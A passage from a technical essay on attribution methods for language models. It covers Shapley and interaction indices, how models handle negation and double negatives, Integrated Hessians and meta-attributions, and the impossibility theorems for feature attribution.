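| Reversal: "not", "good" | 0 | −1 | 3 | −2 | −4 |

The two sentences about the director each have a Shapley value of 2, as do "excellent" and "superb". But deleting the sentence with the birthplace removes all 4 points, while deleting "superb" removes 1. Even without negation, features with equal Shapley values can differ greatly in the effect of deleting them.

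An interaction reverses a feature's effect when it opposes the feature's separate effect and is larger than it. The sign of an interaction is not enough to identify its kind, because it is negative both for "excellent" and "superb" together and for "not good", and positive both for the director sentences and for "never fails".

A double negative is an especially bad case for single scores because the effects of both words change direction. In the acting sentence, "never" and "fails" each raise or lower the rating depending on whether the other word is present, so no single sign can be right for either. In "not good", only the effect of "good" changes direction. "Not" lowers the rating either way, by 1 alone and by 5 when "good" is present. For synergy and redundancy, the average has the same sign as the effects it averages, so a reader may misjudge the size of an effect but not its direction.

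Negation is less regular in ordinary language. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) lists sentiment scores for short phrases, and phrases with the same negator have widely varying scores even when the negated words are similar in sentiment. "Never good" has a score of −0.542, "never easy" −0.112 and "never better" 0.666. "Never" reverses "good", leaves "easy" close to neutral and turns "better" into high praise. A fixed contribution for "never" could not account for all three scores.

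### Whether models combine a negator with a negative word

This argument assumes that the model reverses "never fails". A cruder model might just count negative words and rate the sentence −6, and single scores of −3 and −4 would then describe it perfectly. Single scores therefore suit a model better when it handles double negatives badly, so the strength of the objection depends on how trained models handle them.

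It also depends on what the two negatives should do, because they do not always cancel. *From No to Know* (2025) gives the African American Vernacular English sentence "I ain't got no money", where the second negative strengthens the first, and the French "Je ne fais rien" (I do nothing), which needs two markers to express one negation. Even where the negatives cancel, the result may be weaker than plain praise. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) discusses litotes, an understatement made with an added negative, such as "not bad", in which "not not x" need not mean x. A fair test is whether the pair raises the rating, even if by less than "good" would.

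Strictly speaking, "never fails" combines one grammatical negator with a verb that has a negative meaning. "Not bad" similarly combines a negator with a negative adjective. Studies of phrases like these are more directly relevant to the acting sentence than studies of "not" alone.

The most direct evidence comes from an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) trained one on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews with a sentiment label for every phrase as well as every review.

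Their method, contextual decomposition, masks nothing. It picks a phrase and splits the running summary at every step into a part that comes only from that phrase and a part that involves any other word. The difficulty is that the network passes sums of contributions through curved functions and then multiplies the results together. For the curved functions, Murdoch and colleagues give each contribution its average effect over all the orders in which the contributions could be added. With two contributions $y_1$ and $y_2$, the share of $y_1$ in $\tanh(y_1+y_2)$ is

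$$L(y_1)=\tfrac12\Big(\big[\tanh(y_1)-\tanh(0)\big]+\big[\tanh(y_1+y_2)-\tanh(y_2)\big]\Big)$$

This is the same Shapley rule, applied inside the network to at most four contributions at a time. Once every curve is written as a sum, the products multiply out into separate terms. A term counts towards the phrase if it involves nothing outside it. After the last word, the network's final weights turn the phrase's part of the summary into a score.

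To study negation, they searched the treebank's training set for phrases of fewer than ten words that began with a negating expression, such as "not", "never" or "lacks", followed by something positive or negative. They measured the interaction by subtracting the score of the negating expression and the score of the rest from the score of the whole phrase. They then compared phrases that negation made positive, like "isn't a bad film", with phrases that it made negative, like "isn't very interesting".

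The two groups were clearly separated. Their interactions lay at the outer edges of the range for short phrases, so the LSTM handled negation differently from an ordinary pair of words. Leave-one-out was the only competing method that could produce interaction scores. It detected some of the negations, but its two groups overlapped noticeably around zero, so it missed many.

In the worked example, the same subtraction with leave-one-out scores gives 2 − 6 − 5 = −9. The size is right but the sign is wrong, because leave-one-out measures what is lost when features are removed. Flipping the sign is easy, but it would not separate two overlapping groups.

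Murdoch and colleagues compared the LSTM's internal representations of interactions and found that those closest to "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails". This suggests that the LSTM had learned something common to a negator followed by a negative word. However, they call the evidence anecdotal, and the phrases came from the data used to train and tune the model.

They also criticise single-word scores more broadly. In "used to be my favorite", the four rival methods scored "favorite" as neutral or strongly negative, while contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. In reviews with a long stretch of sentiment opposite to the overall rating, integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive stretches. I'd hesitate to call all of these scores mistakes, since a positive word can lower its sentence's rating,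 as "good" does after "not". But they would mislead anyone who wants to know the sentiment the model assigns to the phrase itself.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a similar hint from a transformer, the small GPT-2 model, which has an internal direction that tracks whether a word is positive or negative. When the context negates "fail", "doubt" or "uncertain", the word's position along this direction is negative in the first couple of layers and becomes positive a few layers later. The acting sentence requires nearly the same change. However, the finding is a correlation and does not establish that the model's output depends on the change.

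Some models fail to handle double negatives. *M2Lens* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021) presents a visual tool for inspecting models that judge sentiment in video from a speaker's words, voice and facial expressions. A language researcher used it to examine a transformer trained on clips of people reviewing films on YouTube. Among the clips with large errors in which the words dominated the prediction, he found 21 that contained "not", always with a negative influence. Two of the examples had double negatives, "not … sin" and "not … bad". The tool marked both parts of each as signs of negative sentiment, although the speakers were mildly positive. He concluded that the model tended to treat the two parts separately, and suggested training it on more double negatives or rewriting them as positive phrases beforehand.

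This is one person's reading of a few clips. The reasoning is also flawed because M2Lens relies on importance scores for single features, such as those from SHAP, and these can be negative for both words even when the model combines them. If the full sentence in the worked example got −1 instead of 3, the interaction would be 5, which is large, but the Shapley values would be −0.5 for "never" and −1.5 for "fails". Both words would look negative because the model doesn't combine them strongly enough to make the sentence positive. The large errors on these clips are good evidence that the model got double negatives wrong, but the scores alone can't establish that it treated the two words separately.

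### What a single "not" does inside a language model

Research on newer models has mostly used one negator at a time. It can answer the more basic question of whether "not" changes the contributions of other words or just adds its own.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a case in which the interaction is visible in the network's weights. They trained a six-layer transformer on simple children's stories and replaced some of its usual layers with bilinear ones. Each output of a bilinear layer is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs:

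$$\sum_{i,j} b_{ij}\,x_i x_j$$

The weight $b_{ij}$ is the strength of the interaction between inputs $i$ and $j$, so there is no need to estimate it by masking. One output of such a layer becomes active on words like "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" and "nice" more likely to come next. It depends on two internal signals occurring together, one that indicates a negation word and one that has been making negative words more likely. Each has little effect alone. For example, if a word like "sad" is likely to come next in a story but "not" appears first, the layer makes "good" more likely to follow.

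Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. A simplified version with only two components correlated fairly well with the output's activity (0.66), and better when activity was high (0.76). The circuit shows that a transformer can implement negation as a product, but the model is small and predicts the next word rather than judging a review.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, explain why a model can't handle negation by adding up what each word suggests. A model can complete "The Colosseum is in the country of" with Italy by adding what "Colosseum" suggests to what "country" suggests. The same method fails on "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", because "not" can attach to any concept and suggests nothing in particular.

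The researchers wrote 648 pairs of prompts, each with and without a negation, and tested six open-weight models on a choice between two answers. Without the negation, the models preferred the right answer 92% to 97% of the time. With it, they did so only 45% to 58% of the time, which is close to chance, and produced completions like "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Yet in at least 95% of pairs, adding the negation moved the model's preference towards the right answer. The shift was often too small, as in the modified worked example, where the interaction has the right sign but isn't big enough.

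Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention in the later layers, which promotes words that commonly go with the negated concept. When they disabled attention from a certain layer onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama 3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral. These are the best results over all the layers they tried, so they somewhat overstate the gains. They also found that the middle layers of both models construct a representation of the negated idea, so that "not gas" promotes "solid", and suppress the original idea. Another language model labelled the promoted and suppressed words and found signs of construction in more than 80% of examples and of suppression in more than 30%.

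Newer commercial models have the same weakness. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six benchmarks, to get questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the eight models had answered the original question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. People rarely ask such questions, so these rates are probably a poor guide to everyday use. But models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it originally, which fits the idea that the correction for negation is too weak to overturn the original answer.

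Yoon and colleagues describe a different mechanism from the one in Zhou and colleagues' paper. When a model did change its answer, they found that it suppressed the original one and promoted a default answer of the same type, such as Paris for a capital city. They regard weak suppression as a key source of failure, while Zhou and colleagues found construction to be the more prominent process. The tasks may explain some of the difference, because "not a gas" leaves only a few alternatives, which a model can represent directly, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city in the world. Under either mechanism, the effect of "not" depends on what it negates, so the model is not additive.

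A third study might seem to conflict with the first two. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, averaged the difference in a model's internal activity between sentences with and without a negation. They then added that average to the activity while the model translated a sentence, to see whether a negation would appear in the translation, or subtracted it to see whether one would disappear. For English sentences, adding it worked in 87% to 99% of cases across six models, and subtracting it worked in 77% to 95%. Using random directions instead typically had no effect.

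Negation is not additive even if adding a fixed direction produces it. In an additive model, each word's fixed contribution would go straight into the output. Here the addition takes place inside the network, and the later layers still have to combine the direction with the rest of the sentence. For example, subtracting the direction turned "We are unwilling to participate" into "We want to participate", a change that only makes sense for that sentence.

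Before any intervention, the models translated negation almost perfectly, although models of the same kind did badly on negated questions. Translation is easier in one respect, because the model has to reproduce the "not" in the other language without having to infer what follows from it.

### Tests with two negatives

These studies don't establish how current models handle two negatives. Nguyen and colleagues leave implicit negatives such as "fail" and "lack" to future work, and Zhou and colleagues study only explicit markers like "not". Their results are hard to extend to double negatives. If a model represents negation by shifting its representation in one direction, two negators might shift it twice as far, when the second should undo the first, so a model could pass every test with one "not" and still get "never fails" wrong.

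*Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) compared double negation with single negation by testing what a later sentence can refer to. After "Ann doesn't own a car", the sentence "It is red" makes no sense, because there is no car. After "It isn't true that Ann doesn't own a car", it does make sense. A model that handles double negation correctly should therefore give the continuation a higher probability after the double negative. Three of the models had difficulty with this comparison, and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B gave the continuation a higher probability after the single negative.

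The result is hard to interpret. Sentences with double negatives are more complicated and presumably rarer, which could lower the probability of whatever follows. Adding "in fact" to the continuation put the double negative ahead, but it also made every model rank the single negative above the plain positive statement, which is clearly wrong. This is probably because "in fact" often follows double negatives, so the models may have been responding to a familiar phrase rather than to the meaning.

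Second-hand evidence suggests that models also have trouble with negation in more practical settings. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit by Elkins and Chun, who found that open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% of the time under compound negation. The negatives in a compound negation don't always cancel, so this result suggests at most that extra negatives make the task harder.

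The interaction can be measured directly for any particular model and sentence, without relying on these studies. Two words allow only four versions of a sentence, so four runs of the model give every rating and the exact interaction. This is practical only because someone has already picked out "never" and "fails". In a longer prompt, nobody knows in advance which pairs to try.

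## The case for scoring combinations of features

Suppose someone asks a language model in which country a film's director was born, and the prompt contains three relevant sentences. Sentence A names the director, B gives the town where that person was born, and C mentions that the town is in Norway. Here are invented log-odds for the answer "Norway" with each selection of sentences:

| Sentences kept | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
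|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

C helps a little by itself because it contains the word "Norway". Apart from that, the model needs all three.

The Shapley values are 2 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. As with "never" and "fails", an additive model could have the same scores and behave differently. If B is unreliable and has to be removed, the additive model keeps 5 of its 7 points, while the model in the table keeps 1.

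People who want to score combinations would say of the table that C adds 1, and that A, B and C together add another 6. This description uses two numbers, one fewer than the Shapley values, and reproduces all eight outputs exactly. It also shows the reader that the answer depends on a chain of three facts, any of which can break it. The best argument for naming groups is that when features work together, the group is often the simplest accurate thing to report.

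### Möbius coefficients

The 1 and the 6 are Möbius coefficients. The Möbius coefficient of a group is what remains of its effect after we subtract the coefficients of all the smaller groups inside it. It is the quantity $w(T)$ from the derivation of Shapley values, and for the three sentences it works out as

$$w(ABC)=v(ABC)-v(AB)-v(AC)-v(BC)+v(A)+v(B)+v(C)-v(\varnothing)=7-0-1-1+0+0+1-0=6$$

As in that derivation, $v(S)$ is the sum of the coefficients of all groups inside $S$, where the empty group's coefficient is $v(\varnothing)$. For example, with B and C present, the sum is 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, as in the table.

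This description loses no information, but it isn't necessarily shorter than a list of the outputs. There are $2^n$ coefficients for $2^n$ outputs, so a prompt with 20 sentences has 1,048,576 coefficients. The description is short only if nearly all of them are close to zero.

The number of non-zero Möbius coefficients depends partly on the kind of interaction. There are few when a model needs every member of a group, and many when any one member is enough. In the company report, any one of three headings is enough for a risk rating of 10, so the coefficients are 10 for each heading, −10 for each pair and 10 for the triple. With ten such headings there would be 1,023 non-zero coefficients, even though the rule can be stated in one short sentence. Another method is to start from the intact report and measure what each removal changes. This would need only one number for the headings, since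 the rating changes only when all of them are removed. But it would need seven numbers for the three sentences about the director, where the output depends on having all three.

### Fitting large interactions into small groups

Most researchers avoid the full list by setting a maximum order, usually two, and scoring only the groups up to that size. For 20 features this gives 210 scores, which are assigned by a rule called an interaction index. If the model has interactions above the maximum order, like the 6 in the example, the index has to account for them in the scores of smaller groups, and the common indices do this differently.

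The building block is the interaction between features $i$ and $j$ when the features in $T$ are also present:

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)$$

For A and B, this is 0 with C masked and 7 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 6 with C present. For a larger group $S$, $\Delta_S$ continues the same pattern of alternating signs, as the Möbius formula does.

The **Shapley interaction index** averages these values over the possible selections $T$:

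$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|S|-|T|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S v(T)$$

The weights give every size of $T$ the same total influence. For A and B, the score is the average of 0 and 6, which is 3. This score equals the Shapley value of A when B is always present, minus the Shapley value of A when B is always masked, and the same holds for any pair. Single features keep their ordinary Shapley values. But the index does not satisfy Completeness. The single scores already add up to 7, and the three pairs add another 9, so the scores are not shares of the output.

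The **Banzhaf interaction index** averages the same differences but gives every selection equal weight, $1/2^{\,n-|S|}$. In a long prompt it therefore mostly describes interactions on half-masked text, as ContextCite's scores do for single features. If ContextCite dropped its penalty, its coefficients would estimate the single-feature Banzhaf values. When two features are merged, the new feature's Banzhaf value is the sum of the old ones, which is useful for text because a word gets the same total score whether it counts as one feature or as two tokens. Like the Shapley interaction index, the Banzhaf interaction index lacks Completeness.

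The **Shapley-Taylor index** restores it. Groups below the maximum order keep their Möbius coefficients, and groups at the maximum share out everything larger. With a maximum of two,

$$ST(i)=w(\{i\}),\qquad ST(i,j)=\sum_{T\supseteq\{i,j\}}\frac{w(T)}{\binom{|T|}{2}}$$

The binomial coefficient is the number of pairs in $T$, so each of the three pairs of sentences gets a score of 2. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) objects that this favours the largest groups too heavily. In the example, the pair A and B scores 2 even though A and B do nothing without C.

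**Faith-Shap**, their alternative, extends KernelSHAP's regression to groups. It keeps the weights $\pi(S)$ and adds a coefficient $e(T)$ for every group up to the maximum order $k$:

$$\min_e\ \sum_{S\subseteq N}\pi(S)\Big(v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\ |T|\le k}e(T)\Big)^2$$

The fit must still be exact for the intact prompt and the fully masked one, so Completeness holds. With $k=2$, each pair of sentences gets 3, A and B get −1 each, and C gets 0. The single scores are this low because the pair scores would otherwise overestimate every version with two sentences. **Faith-Banzhaf** weights every version equally, which minimizes the total squared error but can leave small errors for the intact and fully masked prompts.

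| Index | A | B | C | Each pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 14.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Faith-Shap | −1 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Faith-Banzhaf (constant 0.75) | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 5.5 |

All five rows describe the same eight outputs, but the last three can also serve as surrogates. Over the eight versions of the prompt, Shapley-Taylor has an R² of 0.70, Faith-Shap 0.85 and Faith-Banzhaf 0.89, compared with 0.54 for the best additive fit. The most accurate scores are also the easiest to misread as the effects of single sentences. For example, sentence A never lowers the output, yet its Faith-Shap score is −1, and sentence C raises the output in every version but gets 0. These scores only make sense together with the scores for pairs.

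### Taking gradients twice

Integrated Hessians, which Joseph Janizek and colleagues published in 2021, look for interactions without masking. The method calculates each input's integrated-gradients score, treats that score as a new function, and applies integrated gradients to it again. With a baseline of zero,

$$\psi_{ij}=x_j\int_0^1\frac{\partial\,\text{IG}_i(\alpha x)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

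This is the part of input $i$'s score that the method credits to input $j$.

Baniecki and colleagues illustrate the problem with single-feature scores using $f=x_1+x_1x_2^2$, the function on which they compared Shapley values with integrated gradients. Alone, $x_1$ contributes $x_1$, and $x_2$ contributes nothing because $f$ is zero whenever $x_1$ is zero. The remaining term, $x_1x_2^2$, is the interaction. At $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$, the output is 5, and a correct separation would assign 1 to $x_1$, 0 to $x_2$ and 4 to the interaction.

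| Method | $x_1$ alone | $x_2$ alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficients | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.44 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| Shapley values applied twice | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Integrated Hessians assign five ninths of the interaction to the two inputs separately. The integrated-gradients score of $x_2$ is $\tfrac23x_1x_2^2$, which depends on both inputs, but the method attributes part of it to $x_2$ alone. Applying Shapley values to their own output creates the same problem.

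A reader of the Hessian scores would conclude that $x_2$ matters about as much on its own as it does in combination, when it does nothing on its own. For text, that would mean crediting "not" with an independent effect that belongs to "not good". In practice, second derivatives also vanish in standard ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, and calculating them for long inputs takes a lot of computation.

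### Scores with a direction

Baniecki and colleagues propose meta-attributions as a way to stop the leak. Choose a token $i$ and keep it in the prompt throughout. Mask different selections of the other tokens, and recalculate the score of $i$ each time with whatever attribution method you like. The influence of token $j$ on token $i$ is the average change in that score when $j$ comes back:

$$\varphi_{j\to i}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{1}{(n-1)\binom{n-2}{|S|}}\Big[\phi_i(S\cup\{i,j\})-\phi_i(S\cup\{i\})\Big]$$

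Here $\phi_i(S)$ is the score of $i$ when only the features in $S$ remain. The token's own effect is its score with everything else masked, and this effect plus the influences equals the original score. If the underlying scores are Shapley values, C's score of 3 in the film example splits into 1 from C itself, 1 from A and 1 from B. In the additive model with the same scores, all 3 would come from C itself.

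Keeping $i$ in place prevents leakage. For $f=x_1+x_1x_2^2$, meta-attributions built on integrated gradients correctly give $x_1$ an own effect of 1 and $x_2$ an own effect of 0. They attribute 1.33 of $x_1$'s score to $x_2$, and 2.67 of $x_2$'s score to $x_1$.

Such a difference comes from the way integrated gradients divide a product, so it doesn't establish which input modifies which. With Shapley values underneath, the two directions are always equal (2 and 2 here), whatever the model does. A directed score can still be informative about the attribution method, and about the network's internals if the method uses them. For the puzzling AttnLRP scores in the small transformer that adds whole numbers, the meta-attributions show that the minus sign adds 5.38 to the score of the number after it.

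Baniecki and colleagues tested AttnLRP and its meta version on real prompts, using eight of Google's Gemma 3 models. The models had 1, 4, 12 or 27 billion parameters, and each size came in a version trained only to continue text and one trained to follow instructions. The 21 prompts covered subjects from radiology to contract law, with answers of up to 100 tokens. In each prompt, the researchers had marked two to four pairs of tokens that they expected to interact, such as the two words in "not bad". They ranked all the pairs by score and measured recall, the share of marked pairs that ranked above a cut-off, for cut-offs up to the top 15%.

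Model size made no significant difference. The versions without instruction training gave different results, which the researchers attribute to those models not understanding some of the prompts. The pairs that interacted included "false" and "positive", "market" and "crash", and "sodium" and "metal". Some repeated words, such as two occurrences of "patient", had negative interactions, as expected of redundant information. In a prompt about a chest scan, "pulmonary" scored higher when "embolism" was present, but removing "pulmonary" would have raised the score of "embolism".

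These examples are plausible, but the test is weak. Recall measures agreement with the researchers' expectations about language, and a model might combine words in ways nobody expects. The comparison also favours the new method. For plain AttnLRP, a pair's score was the absolute value of the sum of its two tokens' scores, so a pair with scores of 5 and −5 would score 0 and rank last. Baniecki and colleagues chose this rule to expose what single scores miss, but adding the absolute values would have made the comparison fairer. They call the analysis illustrative and say that a rigorous comparison would need to measure faithfulness.

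Stronger evidence comes from models that match text to images. The task was to locate the objects named in a text among four photographs. On the CLIP model, a single-score method called Grad-ECLIP scored 0.71 with one object named. With four named, it scored 0.25, the same as spreading the credit evenly over the photographs. Its meta version scored 0.76 with one object and 0.84 with four. Interactions are needed here because a single map for the whole text can't show which word goes with which object.

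### Syntax, idioms and metaphor

Interaction scores can also test ideas about how language models handle language. In *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025) calculated Shapley-Taylor scores for pairs of tokens in two older models, GPT-2 and BERT. GPT-2 predicts the next token of a text, and BERT fills in a missing one. They used sentences from Wikipedia, cut to 20 tokens.

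In both models, tokens interacted less when they were further apart, and less when they were further from the token the model was predicting. Singhvi and colleagues conclude that the models treat distant text more like an unordered collection of words.

They then tested whether grammar matters beyond distance. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the words "keys" and "are" have three words between them but are directly linked by grammar. The researchers counted the grammatical links on the path between each pair of words and compared only pairs the same distance apart. In GPT-2, all the statistically significant correlations between the number of links and the strength of interaction were negative, so grammatically closer words interacted more. In BERT, some of the significant correlations were negative and some were positive.

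The GPT-2 correlations range from −0.05 to −0.09. The paper describes the correlation as strong, but even the largest value accounts for less than 1% of the variation in rank. An earlier version, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), reached the opposite conclusion, that BERT's interactions follow syntax more closely than GPT-2's. That version cut sentences at 50 tokens, and the published one describes a different way of estimating the scores. Whatever the reason, a finding that reverses between versions is not good evidence about how either model uses syntax.

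The results on idioms are more convincing. Singhvi and colleagues compared expressions like "close call", whose meanings can't be worked out from their words, with common phrases like "near miss", where each word keeps its meaning. Tokens in both kinds of phrase interacted more than average pairs, and tokens in idioms interacted the most. The words in both kinds often occur together, so co-occurrence alone doesn't explain the difference. In the 2024 version of the paper, BERT also showed stronger interactions within multiword expressions, while GPT-2 did so only at longer distances.

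The researchers' scores are limited because they measure the size of each pair's interaction across the model's whole output but discard its sign. They show that the joint effect of "close" and "call" differs from the sum of their separate effects, but not what the words produce together. Other methods can help show this. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues) used causal tracing, which follows an effect through a network's components, and found early parts of the network that retrieve an idiom's figurative meaning and suppress the literal one.

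Metaphors raise a similar question, because "the meeting was a war" is not about fighting. In *Investigating the Impact of Conceptual Metaphors on LLM-based NLI through Shapley Interactions*, Sengupta, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of sentences, one of them metaphorical, and asked whether the first implied or contradicted the second. The prompt could also include the metaphor's source domain (such as conflict), its target domain (such as discussion), and an explanation of how the sentences relate.

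One of their analyses treats the three kinds of help as features and the model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, as the output. For Mistral 7B without worked examples, the results were:

| Help added | none | source | target | explanation | source, target | source, explanation | target, explanation | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.632 | 0.547 | 0.681 | 0.839 | 0.643 | 0.803 | 0.833 | 0.845 |

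The source domain by itself lowers F1 by 0.085. Its interactions with the target domain and the explanation are 0.047 and 0.049, and the interaction of all three is 0.001. Together these interactions slightly outweigh the loss, so adding the source domain to the other two features raises F1 by 0.012. Its Shapley value is about −0.04, which would be a reason to leave it out, but the best result includes it.

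In practice, using all three kinds of help together adds little, beating the explanation alone by only 0.006. The explanation's large effect is to be expected, because the explanations in this dataset justify the correct label and so give away much of the answer.

Sengupta and colleagues also scored the phrases of individual sentence pairs. In the example about a faculty meeting that "was a war", the phrase "a war" and the source domain both had high Shapley values. The separate effects favored the wrong answer, but interactions moved the model to the right one. The researchers see this as evidence that the model maps one domain onto another, much as people do, but the scores don't establish this, because a model that merely associated "war" and "conflict" with "aggressive" could produce the same pattern. A test could distinguish these explanations by changing the metaphor while keeping those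 associations, and checking whether the answer changes to match.

### Reading the list and choosing the index

Defenders of single-feature scores reasonably object that a ranking is easier to read than a table of groups, and that directed scores double the length of the table.

The reply is that nobody has to print the whole table. If two groups account for nearly all of the output, as in the film example, a reader needs only two lines. If a thousand groups matter about equally, the list is useless, but a ranking of single features would only look simpler, without being a faithful summary. The strength of this reply depends on how often a few large interactions dominate a prompt, and on whether anyone can find those groups without trying every selection. Larger units also help. Sengupta and colleagues divided their sentences into at most nine phrases, which made the scores easier to read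 and kept the number of selections manageable.

The other objection is that users have to choose an index. The four axioms that uniquely determine the Shapley value no longer determine a single rule when groups get scores too. Tsai and colleagues explain that earlier proposals got a unique rule by adding axioms, such as the relation between pairs and single scores in the Shapley interaction index, which they consider less natural than the original four. They instead require the scores to fit the model's outputs well, but users still have to decide which outputs matter most, and different weights lead to Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf. The number of indices to choose from keeps growing, and software by Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, can calculate up to ten.

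An interaction method's configuration also affects its scores. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) knew which rules the scores should reveal because they had trained the networks to follow artificial grammars perfectly. Some interaction methods recovered the rules, but only under specific configurations.

Single-feature scores also depend on which rule the analyst chooses, such as Shapley values or integrated gradients. But this dependence is a stronger objection to interaction scores, because the analyst has to choose a maximum order as well, meaning the largest number of features scored together.

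The five indices in the table can disagree about a pair of features only if the pair belongs to a larger interaction, as every pair does in the film example. When a model has no interactions above order two, all five give every pair exactly its Möbius coefficient. For "never" and "fails" with the rest of the sentence fixed, they all give 9. An analyst can therefore compare indices to check an explanation. If two of them give clearly different scores to the same pair, the maximum order is too low and the explanation is missing a larger group. The analyst can fix this by finding and reporting that group, rather than by looking for the index that splits it most fairly.

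## The case for testing the model directly

Most people who read attribution scores want to predict something, such as whether a review would still count as praise without "fails", or whether a loan applicant would do better with a higher income. Both kinds of score can suggest an answer, but it is simpler to change the input and run the model again.

Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim make the mathematical case for testing the model directly in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. They argue that understanding a model isn't a well-defined goal until someone names a concrete task. They prove that, for some common tasks, two of the most popular attribution methods may do no better than random guessing.

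### One score, several behaviours

The theorem covers every attribution method with these two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the output on this input minus the average output over a set of reference inputs. (A fully masked prompt is one possible reference.)
- **Linearity:** if a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

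SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. LIME, ContextCite and leave-one-out lack completeness, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

The theorem also assumes that features vary over a range, as income does, and that the model could be any function made of straight segments. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for that. Finally, it requires some reference inputs to lie outside the range of values the user is asking about.

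In an additive model with one function $f_j$ for each feature, completeness and linearity leave only one possible score:

$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}\big[f_j(X_j)\big]$$

Here $x_j$ is the feature's actual value and $X_j$ is its value in a randomly chosen reference input. The score depends on $f_j(x_j)$ and on the average of $f_j$ over the references. It does not depend on whether $f_j$ is rising or falling at $x_j$, which is what the loan applicant needs to know.

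Suppose a lending model uses only income, in thousands of dollars, and returns a probability of approval. The applicant earns 50, and the reference is an income of 0. Here are four invented models, each made of straight lines between the points shown:

| Model | Income 0 | 45 | 50 | 55 | Score of income | Effect of earning 5 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | none |
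| B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.2 |

Models A, B and C give this applicant the same prediction and the same income score, but a raise has no effect in A, helps in B and hurts in C. Model D behaves the same as B for incomes near 50, but its income score is 0. The income scores would not change if the same function of the applicant's age were added to all four models.

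### From a score to a guess

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's conclusion as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the model's output stays flat as income goes from 45 to 55, and the alternative that it varies substantially. The user needs a rule for deciding between them from the scores, such as "conclude that the output varies if the score is above 0.2".

The rule's specificity is the probability that it correctly accepts a flat model, and its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly detects a varying one. Both are 1 for a perfect rule. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a biased coin, answering "varies" with probability $q$, has a sensitivity of $q$ and a specificity of $1-q$, which add up to 1. The theorem is that no rule based on complete and linear scores can beat that sum:

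$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

The table shows the idea of the proof. A is flat and B varies, but they have the same score, so any rule based on the score must treat them alike. If the rule answers "varies" with probability $r$, it is right about B with probability $r$ and about A with probability $1-r$, which add up to 1. The theorem's sensitivity and specificity are for the models where the rule does worst, so their sum can't exceed 1. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because every possible score belongs to some flat model and some varying one.

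Bilodeau and colleagues tested what happens with ordinary training, since a user might object that nobody trains models to be as awkward as these. They repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on real data, including a dataset on wine quality and the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They then used SHAP and integrated-gradients scores to infer whether each network's output rises or falls as a feature increases, and whether it responds to the feature at all. Finally, they checked these inferences against the network's actual behaviour.

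The combinations of sensitivity and specificity were close to those expected from random guessing. Some rules were right more than half the time, but only because one answer was more common than the other. If 80% of features have no effect, someone who always answers "no effect" is right 80% of the time. The results are presented as curves, with no single number for how far the scores were from guessing, so they support only the rough conclusion that the scores did about as well as guessing.

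### What carries over to prompts

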